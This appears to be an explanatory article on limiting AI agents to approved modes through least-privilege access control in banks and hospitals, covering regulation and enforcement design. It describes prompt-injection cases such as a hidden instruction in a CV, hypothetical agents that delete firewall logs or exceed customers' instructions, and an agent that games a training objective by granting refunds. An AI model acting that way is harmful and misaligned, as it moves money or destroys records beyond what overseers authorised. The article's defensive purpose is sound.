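# Least-Privilege Scoping of AI Agents to Approved Modes in Regulated Production Systems

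## What does it mean to limit an AI agent to approved modes?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and takes actions through software tools, often over many steps. A chatbot that only produces text can explain a bank's fees, while an agent with access to the bank's account records can look up the fees a customer paid and, if the bank has connected the right software, refund them. Banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations now connect agents to live systems and try to limit each agent to what its job requires. Computer scientists worked on the same problem for people and ordinary programs in the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary dates from then.

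A bank might use an AI agent for customer service. If a customer reports being charged the same monthly fee twice, the agent might look up the account, find the two charges, draft a refund and issue it. Each step goes through a tool, which is a function outside the model that the agent can call. One tool searches transactions, another fills in a refund form, and another moves the money. The model only writes a request, such as the name of the refund tool with an account number and an amount. Ordinary software then carries out the request or refuses it.

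An entitlement is a recorded right of a person or agent to perform a particular action on a particular resource, such as reading the transactions on one customer's current account. An agent's tools may not match its entitlements. For example, a bank's lookup tool might work on every account at the bank, while the agent's entitlement covers only the account of the customer in the conversation. The agent's scope is everything it is permitted to do at a given moment, including the tools, operations, data, amounts and recipients allowed and how long the permission lasts.

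An approved mode is a named way of operating that the organisation has authorised for an agent. The refund agent could run in any of these:

| Mode | Look up the account | Draft a refund | Issue a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Yes | No | No |
| Propose | Yes | Yes | No; an employee issues it |
| Execute below a limit | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to the limit; an employee issues anything larger |

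"Approved mode" and its variant "sanctioned mode" are working descriptions, not standard technical terms. Security specialists have phrases that cover some of the same ground. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a range from human approval of an agent's actions to autonomous action. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, uses the term "graduated autonomy".

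The name of a mode doesn't fully define what an agent can access. "Read only" rules out moving money but doesn't specify whose records the agent can read. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives, as one example of an overly broad permission, a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. That bot could be read only and still have far too much access. A bank that approves a mode therefore still has to translate it into specific entitlements.

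### Least privilege and its companions

The usual guide for that translation is least privilege, the principle that each person or program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 as one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage. For example, a faulty program cannot issue a wrong refund if it has no permission to issue refunds. They also argued that the principle narrows audits, because when someone misuses a privilege, investigators need to examine only the programs that held it. Permissions that an agent holds but does not need for its approved work are called over-privilege, even if the agent never uses them.

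Least privilege has little effect unless the system enforces it. Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the underlying authority may have changed since then. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that if an agent system evaluates entitlements only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow". If a manager lowers the refund limit at noon, the new limit should apply to a conversation that began at 11:55.

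Their principle of fail-safe defaults, now more often called deny by default, means that nobody has access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. For example, if a supplier adds a tool that changes a customer's postal address, and the bank keeps a list of what the agent may do, the agent can't use the tool until someone adds it to the list. If someone forgets, a refused request soon reveals the omission. If the bank instead lists only what the agent may not do, the agent can use the tool from the first day, and if it shouldn't have that access, nobody has a reason to complain, at least until someone abuses it.

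The enforcement point is the component that applies such rules. It sits outside the model and allows or refuses each action before it takes effect.

### Roles and attributes

A large bank has to write these rules for thousands of people and programs. Administrators once commonly wrote them user by user, which was costly and prone to error. Under role-based access control, they instead attach permissions to roles and then make users members of the appropriate roles, as Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn described in *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* (1995). A bank can define "refund clerk" once, and moving an employee out of that role takes away all of that role's permissions at once. By 2010, most users in enterprises of 500 or more were working under this model, according to an analysis by the research institute RTI International that appears in NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC*.

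Attribute-based access control decides each request by testing attributes of the requester, the object and the operation, and sometimes of the surroundings, such as the time of day. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a hospital rule that lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the medical records of heart patients. A nurse practitioner who joins the department gains access as soon as the hospital records the new post, and nobody has to edit the rule.

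The refund agent needs attribute-based control because its most important limit changes with every conversation. It may touch only the account of the customer it is serving, and creating a new role for each customer would be impractical. A role can still set the outer boundary (this agent handles only fee refunds) while attributes narrow it to one account and one amount. NIST describes attribute-based control as potentially easy to set up but complex to manage. A rule that tests the customer's identity also gives the wrong result whenever the system has the wrong customer on record.

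### The confused deputy

A system can follow all of its access rules and still let someone do what the rules were meant to prevent. In the classic account, *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told what he called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

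Hardy explained that the compiler ran with authority from both the company and the user, and had no way to mark which one authorised a given write. A confused deputy is a program in this position that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Users would give the compiler a token for their output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it. Hardy also observed that the compiler's code had been correct until the engineers added the licence.

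The refund agent is in the same position as the compiler if it signs in through a service account (a login for software rather than a person) that can reach every customer's records. If a customer types in a stranger's account number, the agent has rights over that account even though the customer does not. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical case with more at stake. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then approve payments and alter contracts. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every recorded action.

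### Why agents strain the older ideas

Tymshare's engineers could at least read the compiler's code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar contrast between phone apps and agents. An app's developer knows what the app does and can request a fixed list of permissions, and an analyst can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent takes a request in plain language, and a model picks its actions during the task, so there is no such program to inspect. The paper's example is a browser agent whose user tells it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Least privilege would allow the agent to open that page and write in the comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions.

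Booth and colleagues asked for public comment on how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reported that their paper drew over 600 formal responses. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to agents, but that fixed, hand-written access policies "quickly become inadequate" as an agent's plans change. Their objection to fixed policies is convincing for a general assistant with a browser and an inbox, but less so for the refund agent, because a bank can cap refunds without knowing which ones customers will request.

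Untrusted text is a harder problem, and narrowing the agent's job does not remove it. The refund agent reads customers' messages, the letters they upload and the descriptions that merchants attach to payments. Any of these may contain a planted instruction, an attack called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a candidate who hides a line of text in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring model to approve the application. David C points out that programmers found a real cure for a similar attack on databases, because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model cannot, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and thinks developers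 will probably only ever be able to reduce the risk. Developers also cannot simply block every instruction that comes from outside, since, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool.

David C passes on a rule from other practitioners that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's text. Bank customers cannot issue refunds to themselves, so the rule, taken literally, would limit the refund agent to propose mode once it has read a customer's letter. A bank that wants automatic refunds has to accept some of the remaining risk and contain it by other means, such as a low refund limit.

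Agents also tend to have more tools available than they need. In many set-ups, developers give the model a description of every connected tool at the start of a session, so an agent answering a question about opening hours also has access to the refund tool. A mistake or a planted instruction can trigger any of these extra tools. Agents also choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

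### Ability, instruction and permission

When a bank's staff say that their agent "can't" issue large refunds, they may be giving any of three very different assurances: that the model lacks the ability, that they have told it not to, or that the surrounding system will block the request.

A model's lack of ability is a poor limit on an agent because the organisation does not control what the model can do. A supplier's next model may manage what the last one could not, and models sometimes have skills that their designers did not expect. An entitlement that looked harmless only because the model seemed unable to misuse it may not stay harmless.

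Instructions influence what an agent does, whether the bank writes them into the prompt or the developer trains them into the model. But Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, one that holds with a probability that depends on the input and the context. Correctly refusing 99% of unauthorised requests would be a good result in most of machine learning, but in security, attackers look for the 1% that get through.

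An agent's permissions are the actions the enforcement point will let through, regardless of what the model has concluded. If those permissions are too broad, the enforcement point will reliably allow harmful actions that fall within them. In another hypothetical case from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, a company gives an agent that installs software patches broad write access to its machines. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, since its permissions allow it to delete logs even though its job never requires it.

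A bank still needs instructions for matters that no entitlement can express, such as when to apologise and when a complaint sounds odd enough to pass to a colleague. But it should not rely on instructions alone for a limit that must hold every time.

### What a regulated production system adds

A production system is the live system that an organisation uses to serve its customers, as opposed to a test copy. A wrong refund in production moves real money, and a wrong entry in a hospital patient's live record could affect treatment before anyone notices.

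A regulated organisation must also be able to show afterwards who authorised an action, though the legal duties differ by field and country. Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity to which a system grants authority a principal, and described it as "the unit of accountability". If ten agents share one service account, they are one principal, and nobody can tell from the log which of them issued a refund. Delegation, the passing of authority from a person to an agent or from one agent to another, adds more steps to trace. For a single refund, a useful record would identify the customer who asked, the agent that acted, the entitlement it used and the employee who approved its mode. Booth and colleagues list the link from an agent's actions back to human authorisation among their open questions.

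Narrow scopes do not supply that link and can make it harder to find. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which several agents, each with a limited scope, together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. The logs are fragmented, so the organisation struggles to assign responsibility or demonstrate compliance. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity and forbidding agents to change their own privileges. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Looking up an account exposes private financial data, so even a read-only agent at a bank is hard to reconcile with that advice, and a bank that lets an agent issue refunds needs to justify treating small refunds as low risk.

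## What do regulators ask, and what do banks allow agents to do?

The US has no rule on how much a bank's refund agent may pay out. American supervisors published several documents on AI in 2026, but the one that deals most directly with agents places no new duty on banks. European law is more specific, but its clearest requirement for banks to keep permissions narrow comes from a law on computer security, not from the EU AI Act.

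### The gap in US guidance

Banks have long used statistical models to score borrowers and estimate losses. In April 2026, US supervisors revised their guidance on the risk that such a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The Federal Reserve published the revision as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published it as Bulletin 2026-13. The revised guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, the regulators' usual term for agents. It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not the refund agent.

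On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks. Following an executive order published that October, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, along with their future potential. The framework covers ordinary banking activities, including payments and customer service, so an examiner could apply it to the refund agent.

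Its first component is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use". *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists six things a bank may document before it deploys an agent and again after a material change. The left column below follows that summary, and the right column shows how a bank might complete each item for the refund agent.

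| What the bank may document | Possible entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| What the agent is designed to do | Refund duplicate monthly fees |
| What it is not designed to do | Settle disputes over card purchases |
| Who or what may invoke it | A signed-in customer or a service employee |
| Which data and systems it may access | Fees and transactions on that customer's account |
| Which actions it could take | Draft a refund; issue one of up to $50 |
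| When a person should review or suspend it | A larger refund, or a second request in a month |

This comes close to a full description of the agent's scope, although it has no entry for how long a permission lasts. But it doesn't limit what the agent can do, since a bank could complete every row and still run the agent through a service account that reaches all the bank's customers. The framework addresses that possibility under cybersecurity. Morrison Foerster report that a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, meaning everything an intruder could try to exploit. On that view, an unneeded permission adds risk even if the agent never uses it.

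### How the OCC sorts agents by risk

The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter with the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. A bank may classify an agent by those consequences, how much agency the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee its work. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

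The framework defines risk tiers and includes a method for sorting systems into them, and the OCC labels both illustrative. Morrison Foerster lists the factors a bank could weigh, including whether a decision is reversible, how it affects customers, how sensitive the data is and how broad the agent's permissions are. The refund agent could therefore belong in a higher tier when it issues refunds than when it only proposes them, even with the same model. Since the breadth of permissions is a factor, a bank might also lower an agent's tier by removing permissions it doesn't need.

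The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an action before the agent carries it out, as in propose mode. With a human on the loop, a person actively monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. This could suit an agent that executes refunds below a limit. An employee who reads a list of yesterday's refunds would hardly qualify, because the money has already gone.

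### What force the US documents have

The OCC does not expect banks to assess their own AI with its framework for bank examiners. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that nothing in the framework is meant as an enforceable standard. Most of its suggestions are worded with "may" or "could". Morrison Foerster says the framework still gives banks an idea of what examiners may consider.

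The framework is optional, so an examiner who found that the refund agent could also send international transfers could not charge the bank with breaching it. But the OCC still says that a bank should use its existing risk management to identify, measure, monitor and control the risks AI brings. The examiner could therefore ask why a refund agent needs to send transfers, and the bank would need to justify that access.

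A bank would still be responsible for an agent it bought from a supplier. On 11 September 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, banks would remain liable for what their service providers do when performing regulated banking activities. The agencies took comments until 16 November and intend to withdraw their 2023 guidance once the new version is final.

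US brokerage firms have a separate supervisor, an industry body called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond the scope and authority the user intended, and that their multi-step reasoning can make results difficult to trace. It suggested that firms consider where a person should step in and how to restrict an agent's actions, monitor its access to systems and data, and record its decisions. Like the OCC's framework, the report creates no new legal requirements.

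### What JPMorgan told the Financial Stability Board

International guidance is developing along similar lines. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across major economies, consulted in 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. JPMorgan Chase's reply, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, is dated 22 July. It endorses the FSB's approach, which it describes as risk-based and proportionate to how a firm uses each system, and sets out the bank's view of how firms should govern agents.

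JPMorgan argues that, unlike a service account that runs fixed instructions, an agent chooses its own tools and actions. Besides checking the agent's identity, a firm therefore has to establish which action it permits, in what circumstances, under whose authority and with what evidence. The bank recommends that firms consider limiting an agent's identity, access and possible actions to the least privilege needed for its approved purpose. For riskier agents, it suggests checking authority again when the agent tries to act, since tests before deployment may not reveal everything it will do.

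JPMorgan also advises firms to decide in advance when an agent must stop or ask for approval. They might prohibit some actions and require one or two people to approve others. The refund agent, for example, could be barred from transferring money to outside accounts, and could need one approval for a $500 refund and two for a $5,000 refund. The bank warns that human review has practical limits, and advises firms to examine patterns of approvals and overrides for signs of rubber-stamping. One sign would be an employee who approves every proposed refund within two seconds.

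For accountability, JPMorgan recommends records that let a firm reconstruct who authorised an important action, under which scope, and how authority passed from one agent to another. Booth and colleagues had listed this link to human authorisation among their open questions. JPMorgan does not say how to build such records.

JPMorgan's reply to the FSB is better evidence of what a large bank thinks sensible than of what banks do. The bank is still building the control framework it describes for more advanced agents, and it says that many of these practices are new and that firms do not yet apply them uniformly. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it asks the FSB to avoid prescriptive technical requirements for banks but proposes minimum controls for their technology suppliers. There is a reasonable case for the supplier controls, because a bank can't inspect a supplier's agent without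 the supplier's help, but accepting both proposals would leave banks with more freedom than their suppliers.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November. It sets out what the FCA expects of technology providers, social media platforms and financial firms that want to develop or deploy agentic products in the financial sector. In 2025 the FCA said it planned no special rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. Those include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for their areas of the business. A British bank therefore already needs to know which executive is accountable for the area where its refund agent works.

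### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places many of its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. In finance, these include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. An agent that scores loan applicants would generally be high-risk, while one that only refunds duplicate fees probably would not.

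Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they operate. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight must suit the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. Apart from a special rule for remote biometric identification, the article does not require a person to approve each result, so it allows for an agent that acts within limits.

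Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already face under financial services law.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, part of the digital omnibus package, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including many medical devices.

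### Does an unused permission breach Article 26?

Some commentators on AI compliance claim that a deployer breaches Article 26(1) as soon as its agent holds a permission beyond its approved purpose, even if the agent never uses it. A deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

Article 26(1) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure they follow the instructions for use. It does not mention permissions, entitlements or least privilege. Article 13 sets out what the provider's instructions must contain, such as the system's intended purpose and human oversight measures, but it does not require a list of permissions either.

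The commentators' reading is strongest when the supplier's instructions restrict access. Suppose that a supplier tells lenders to give its credit-scoring agent read-only access to loan applications, and a lender also lets it edit them. The lender has arguably failed to take appropriate measures even if the agent never edits anything, because the duty covers precautions as well as use. The argument is much weaker if the instructions don't cover access, because the lender may be using the agent exactly as instructed, even if it ought to remove the edit permission for other reasons. Neither conclusion is certain, because no authority has yet enforced the duty, which will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

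Whether the AI Act classes an agent as high-risk matters less for a European bank, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies either way. DORA, which has applied to most EU financial firms since January 2025, requires them to limit access to their information and computer systems to what "legitimate and approved functions and activities" need. This provision is plainly meant to prevent unused, unneeded permissions. More detailed rules under DORA name least privilege and require firms to review access rights at least once a year. These duties cover a bank's systems in general, so they apply to the refund agent too.

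Data protection law also limits permissions that involve personal data. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each purpose, and the duty also covers how accessible the data is. A refund agent that can open every customer's account would be difficult to defend under that article, even if its logs record that it opened only the accounts it needed.

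### The health-care counterpart

The closest US rule in health care is the "minimum necessary" standard in the regulations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to make reasonable efforts to limit the health information they use, disclose or request to the minimum needed for the purpose. A hospital must also identify who in its workforce needs access, to which categories of information and under what conditions. A billing agent might need the dates and codes of a patient's treatments but not the notes of a psychiatric consultation.

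The standard doesn't apply to disclosures to a health-care provider for treatment, or to a provider's requests for that purpose. It also doesn't cover information that the patient receives or has authorised the hospital to share, disclosures to the US health department for enforcement, or uses and disclosures that other laws require.

Under the treatment exception, the minimum necessary standard does not limit how much of a patient's record an agent sends to a specialist who will treat the patient. The standard still applies when an agent retrieves records for nurses inside the same hospital, because that is an internal use. The hospital may decide that the nurses treating a patient need the whole record, but it has to make and justify that decision in its policies. Giving the agent access to every patient's record because it works in a clinical department would not meet the standard.

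The minimum necessary standard was written with employees in mind, but HIPAA's separate Security Rule expressly covers software. It requires technical controls that allow only people or software programs with the appropriate access rights to access electronic health information. Both rules protect information, but neither determines whether an agent may change a prescription. A hospital could satisfy the minimum necessary standard even if its agent read one patient's record and then ordered the wrong drug.

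### What financial firms let agents do

The most useful official figures on autonomy in British finance come from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024. Firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% involved fully autonomous decisions. Some of the others were semi-autonomous, which meant that the system made a range of decisions and people handled critical or ambiguous ones. The survey covered AI of every kind, including conventional models, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many agents act alone. Agents have become far more capable since then.

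Derek Waldron, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, told CNBC that the bank's agents can now work on a goal for an hour or two, up from two or three minutes. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* adds that AI systems in its private bank can analyse markets, research and clients' holdings overnight. An agent that runs for longer doesn't necessarily need more authority. One that spends two hours preparing a briefing for a banker may need extensive read access but no permission to trade, while the refund agent needs only seconds to move money.

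Banks have been much less welcoming to agents that their customers bring from elsewhere. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not allow "just any outside agent" into its systems, calling that too risky for clients and the bank (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). A spokesperson said JPMorgan blocks third-party agents when it detects them trying to enter accounts with customers' login details. The bank still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which connect bank accounts to other financial services.

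A customer's password lets an agent attempt almost anything the customer can do online, including sending money, and the bank may be unable to tell whether the customer or the agent is acting. An open banking connection can give the agent narrower access. For instance, Meta's personal agent Muse can connect to accounts through the financial technology company Plaid, with read-only access to balances, transactions and investment holdings.

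*Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that within a week, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab had also refused to let outside AI agents move money. All four firms still let authorised connectors read balances. Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week.

There is good evidence that outside agents were getting into customers' bank accounts, but less evidence that they were causing harm. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that banks had detected personal agents active inside these accounts. The news site Axios reported that some appeared to have exceeded their customers' instructions. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the reported detections.

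Banks also have commercial reasons to keep rivals' agents away from their customers' money. PYMNTS notes that JPMorgan is building its own cash sweep, Smart Cash, and that Schwab is rolling out a product called Charley. The banks' refusal is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the agents are. Their security concern may still be sincere, since sharing a password is a poor way to delegate authority, regardless of who benefits from blocking it.

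A bank can also admit outside agents and restrict what they do. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to assistants including ChatGPT and Claude. Hong reports that customers could ask them to analyse a portfolio, set up a savings plan or place a trade, but had to approve each trade, and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. For trades, this is close to propose mode. An assistant could still recommend a bad investment, but could not buy it without the customer's approval.

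Large US banks differ on whether agents may pay with customers' cards. JPMorgan blocks agents that shop with a card number the customer has given them, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). The payments company Stripe processes agents' purchases with a one-time virtual card, which applies least privilege by limiting what anyone can do with the number afterwards. Merchants say the card counts as a commercial one and costs them more to accept.

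Wider access for agents will depend partly on whether banks can recognise an agent and agree on who pays for its mistakes. Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are developing Poppy, a protocol that would let a personal agent identify itself to a company and obtain the customer's permission. PYMNTS reports that Bank of America is working with agent developers on liability rules.

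## How does a system decide whether an agent may take an action?

The enforcement point decides by comparing each request with the permissions on record. When the request comes from an agent, the enforcement point must also work out whose authority the agent is using and check details that the model generated for that request.

Suppose a customer phones a British bank about a duplicate fee, and an employee asks the refund agent to return £80. The model writes a refund request, but no money has moved yet.

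### From request to refund

The enforcement point first establishes which agent sent the request and which employee it is acting for. It can't rely on the agent for this, because a planted instruction could lead the model to name a manager with a higher refund limit. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent and ignores anything the agent's software reports about the current user. The software signs in with a token that identifies only the software, not the user. A bank could instead take the employee's identity from the employee's own login session.

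The enforcement point then loads the agent's current mode from the bank's records. If the mode appeared only in the agent's prompt, a change of mode might not reach conversations already under way. In propose mode, the agent could draft the £80 refund but not issue it.

The next check covers the operation (here, issuing a refund) and the arguments the model filled in, such as the account and the amount. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends converting arguments to a standard form before checking them. Otherwise, the enforcement point might read "8000" as pence while the payment system reads it as pounds, and a refund approved as £80 would pay out £8,000.

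Some requests also need a person's approval. Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt reading only "Allow this action?" recreates the confused deputy problem, with the employee as the deputy, because employees can't see what authority they are lending. A better prompt shows the operation, its arguments, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The employee can then approve the request once, narrow it, edit it or refuse it. For a refund, the most useful detail might be that the request came from a letter the customer uploaded.

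An approval should also apply to one particular action. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, advise tying each approval to a specific target and change, and checking it again just before execution. Otherwise an agent could obtain approval for an £80 refund to one account and use it to refund a different account.

After the check, the system issues the agent a credential that the payment system will accept. Surapani and colleagues separate this credential, which authorizes a particular action, from the login that identifies the agent's software and lets it make requests. Someone who stole the login could submit requests but could not move money with it directly. In the refund example, the payment credential might cover one payment of £80 to one account and expire after a minute.

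The payment system then executes the refund. If the connection fails at this moment, the agent cannot tell whether the customer received the money. Du and colleagues warn that the other system may have accepted a request even when no answer arrives, so the agent's software should look up the first attempt before making a second. When the *aiAuthZ* gateway refuses an action, it returns an error, so that the agent's software cannot mistake the refusal for a result and tell the customer that a refund is on its way.

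Finally, the system logs the decision, whether or not it allowed the request. Surapani and colleagues propose recording the task, the chain of people and agents behind the request, its arguments, the rule applied and any approval. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human across all their systems.

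A log is also weak evidence if someone can edit it without being detected. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a system in which the agent requests authorisation through a single call, and the server stores its decisions in a chain that accepts additions but no edits. Such chains commonly store a digital fingerprint of each record in the next one. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, tested this method by deleting one record at random in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions. It missed those at the end, because no later record referred to the missing one. Adding periodic certification of the latest record revealed all the deletions.

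Microsoft gave its customers similar advice in July 2026, recommending that each agent have its own identity, with a named human owner and a stated purpose, instead of sharing a password with other agents. The organisation then connects that identity to an approved list of tools and actions. The agent keeps the same identity across tasks, but any extra permission expires when the task that needs it ends. Each system the agent calls should also check the agent's role and scope, even if another component has already done so.

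This is a supplier's view, as Microsoft sells identity and security products that do much of this work, and it offers no measurements of how well the approach performs. But its main recommendations agree with those of Surapani and colleagues, whose review excluded marketing material. Following the advice on identities would also let a bank shut down one misbehaving agent without changing a password that ten others use.

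### The intersection rule

An agent may take an action only if the user, the agent, the mode and the task each allow it. In the language of sets, its effective permission is the intersection of the four:

effective permission = user ∩ agent ∩ mode ∩ task

For amounts of money, this means the lowest limit applies. Suppose the employee may refund up to £500, and the agent may refund up to £100 at a time and £150 per customer per day. The task is to refund duplicate fees to the customer on the phone. The table shows what happens to four requests for that customer on the same day.

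| Request | Mode | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| £80 | Propose | Drafted only | The mode does not allow payment |
| £80 | Execute | Paid | It is within every limit, and the day's total is now £80 |
| £120 | Execute | Refused | The agent's limit is £100 at a time |
| Another £80 | Execute | Refused | The day's total would be £160, and the limit is £150 |

The employee could still issue the £120 refund personally, because it is below £500. The agent could also make a second refund of £70, which would bring the day's total to exactly £150.

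The rule also protects the bank when the user's limit is lower than the agent's. If a trainee with a £50 limit uses the agent, the agent's effective limit falls from £100 to £50. Otherwise, the trainee could get round the £50 limit by asking the agent to make the payment. The same flaw let a user of Hardy's compiler overwrite the billing file.

The daily limit is harder to enforce than the others because it depends on earlier payments, so the enforcement point has to keep a running total for each customer. If two £80 requests arrive at the same moment, both checks may read a total of zero, and the bank pays £160. The system can prevent this by reserving the money as part of the check, so that the total already includes the first £80 when the second request is checked. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) assumes a general version of this property, called linearizability,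 in which every accepted operation takes effect at a single point between the request and the response.

The total also has to include every way of giving the customer money. Tallam describes a support agent that needs approval for large refunds but could pay out the same amount through several small account credits. Tallam proposes attaching the approval requirement to the power to pay out value, whichever tool the agent uses. The refund agent's £150 limit should also count fee waivers and goodwill credits if the agent can issue them.

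Tallam gives a formal version of the intersection rule for cases in which authority passes through several hands. If K₀ is the set of permissions held by the person who started the task, and K₁ to Kₙ are the sets held by each agent or person further along, then the effective set is

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

after the system has removed every permission that has expired. In Tallam's banking example, a customer's request goes to a service representative and then to an agent. The representative may be able to open thousands of accounts, but customer A's authorisation covers only A's account. The intersection therefore excludes customer B's.

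One part of this scheme looks unsafe for a bank. Tallam uses the permissions that each person held when they delegated the task, and deliberately ignores any later changes. A task could therefore keep refund rights until they expire, even if the bank has since withdrawn them from the employee. Short expiry times reduce the problem. A bank can avoid it by looking up the employee's current permissions before each payment, though this requires an extra query.

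The task is the hardest of the four sets to write down. "Refund this customer's duplicate fees" fits a template with an account, a type of fee and a maximum, but "triage these tickets" does not specify which records the agent may change. Surapani and colleagues found no widely adopted vocabulary for expressing such tasks in a form that other systems can enforce. Researchers are trying to derive the limits automatically, but until that works well, the rule will be most useful for narrow, repetitive jobs.

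### Why the check belongs outside the model

If a bank instead gave the model the refund rules and asked it to apply them, a planted instruction could sway the decision. Surapani and colleagues argue against placing the authorisation check inside the component that training optimises, for a reason that applies even if no customer tries to cheat. Developers train agents on measurable objectives that only approximate what they want, and agents sometimes learn to meet the measure while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent rewarded in training for closing complaints quickly might learn to grant refunds because they close complaints fastest.

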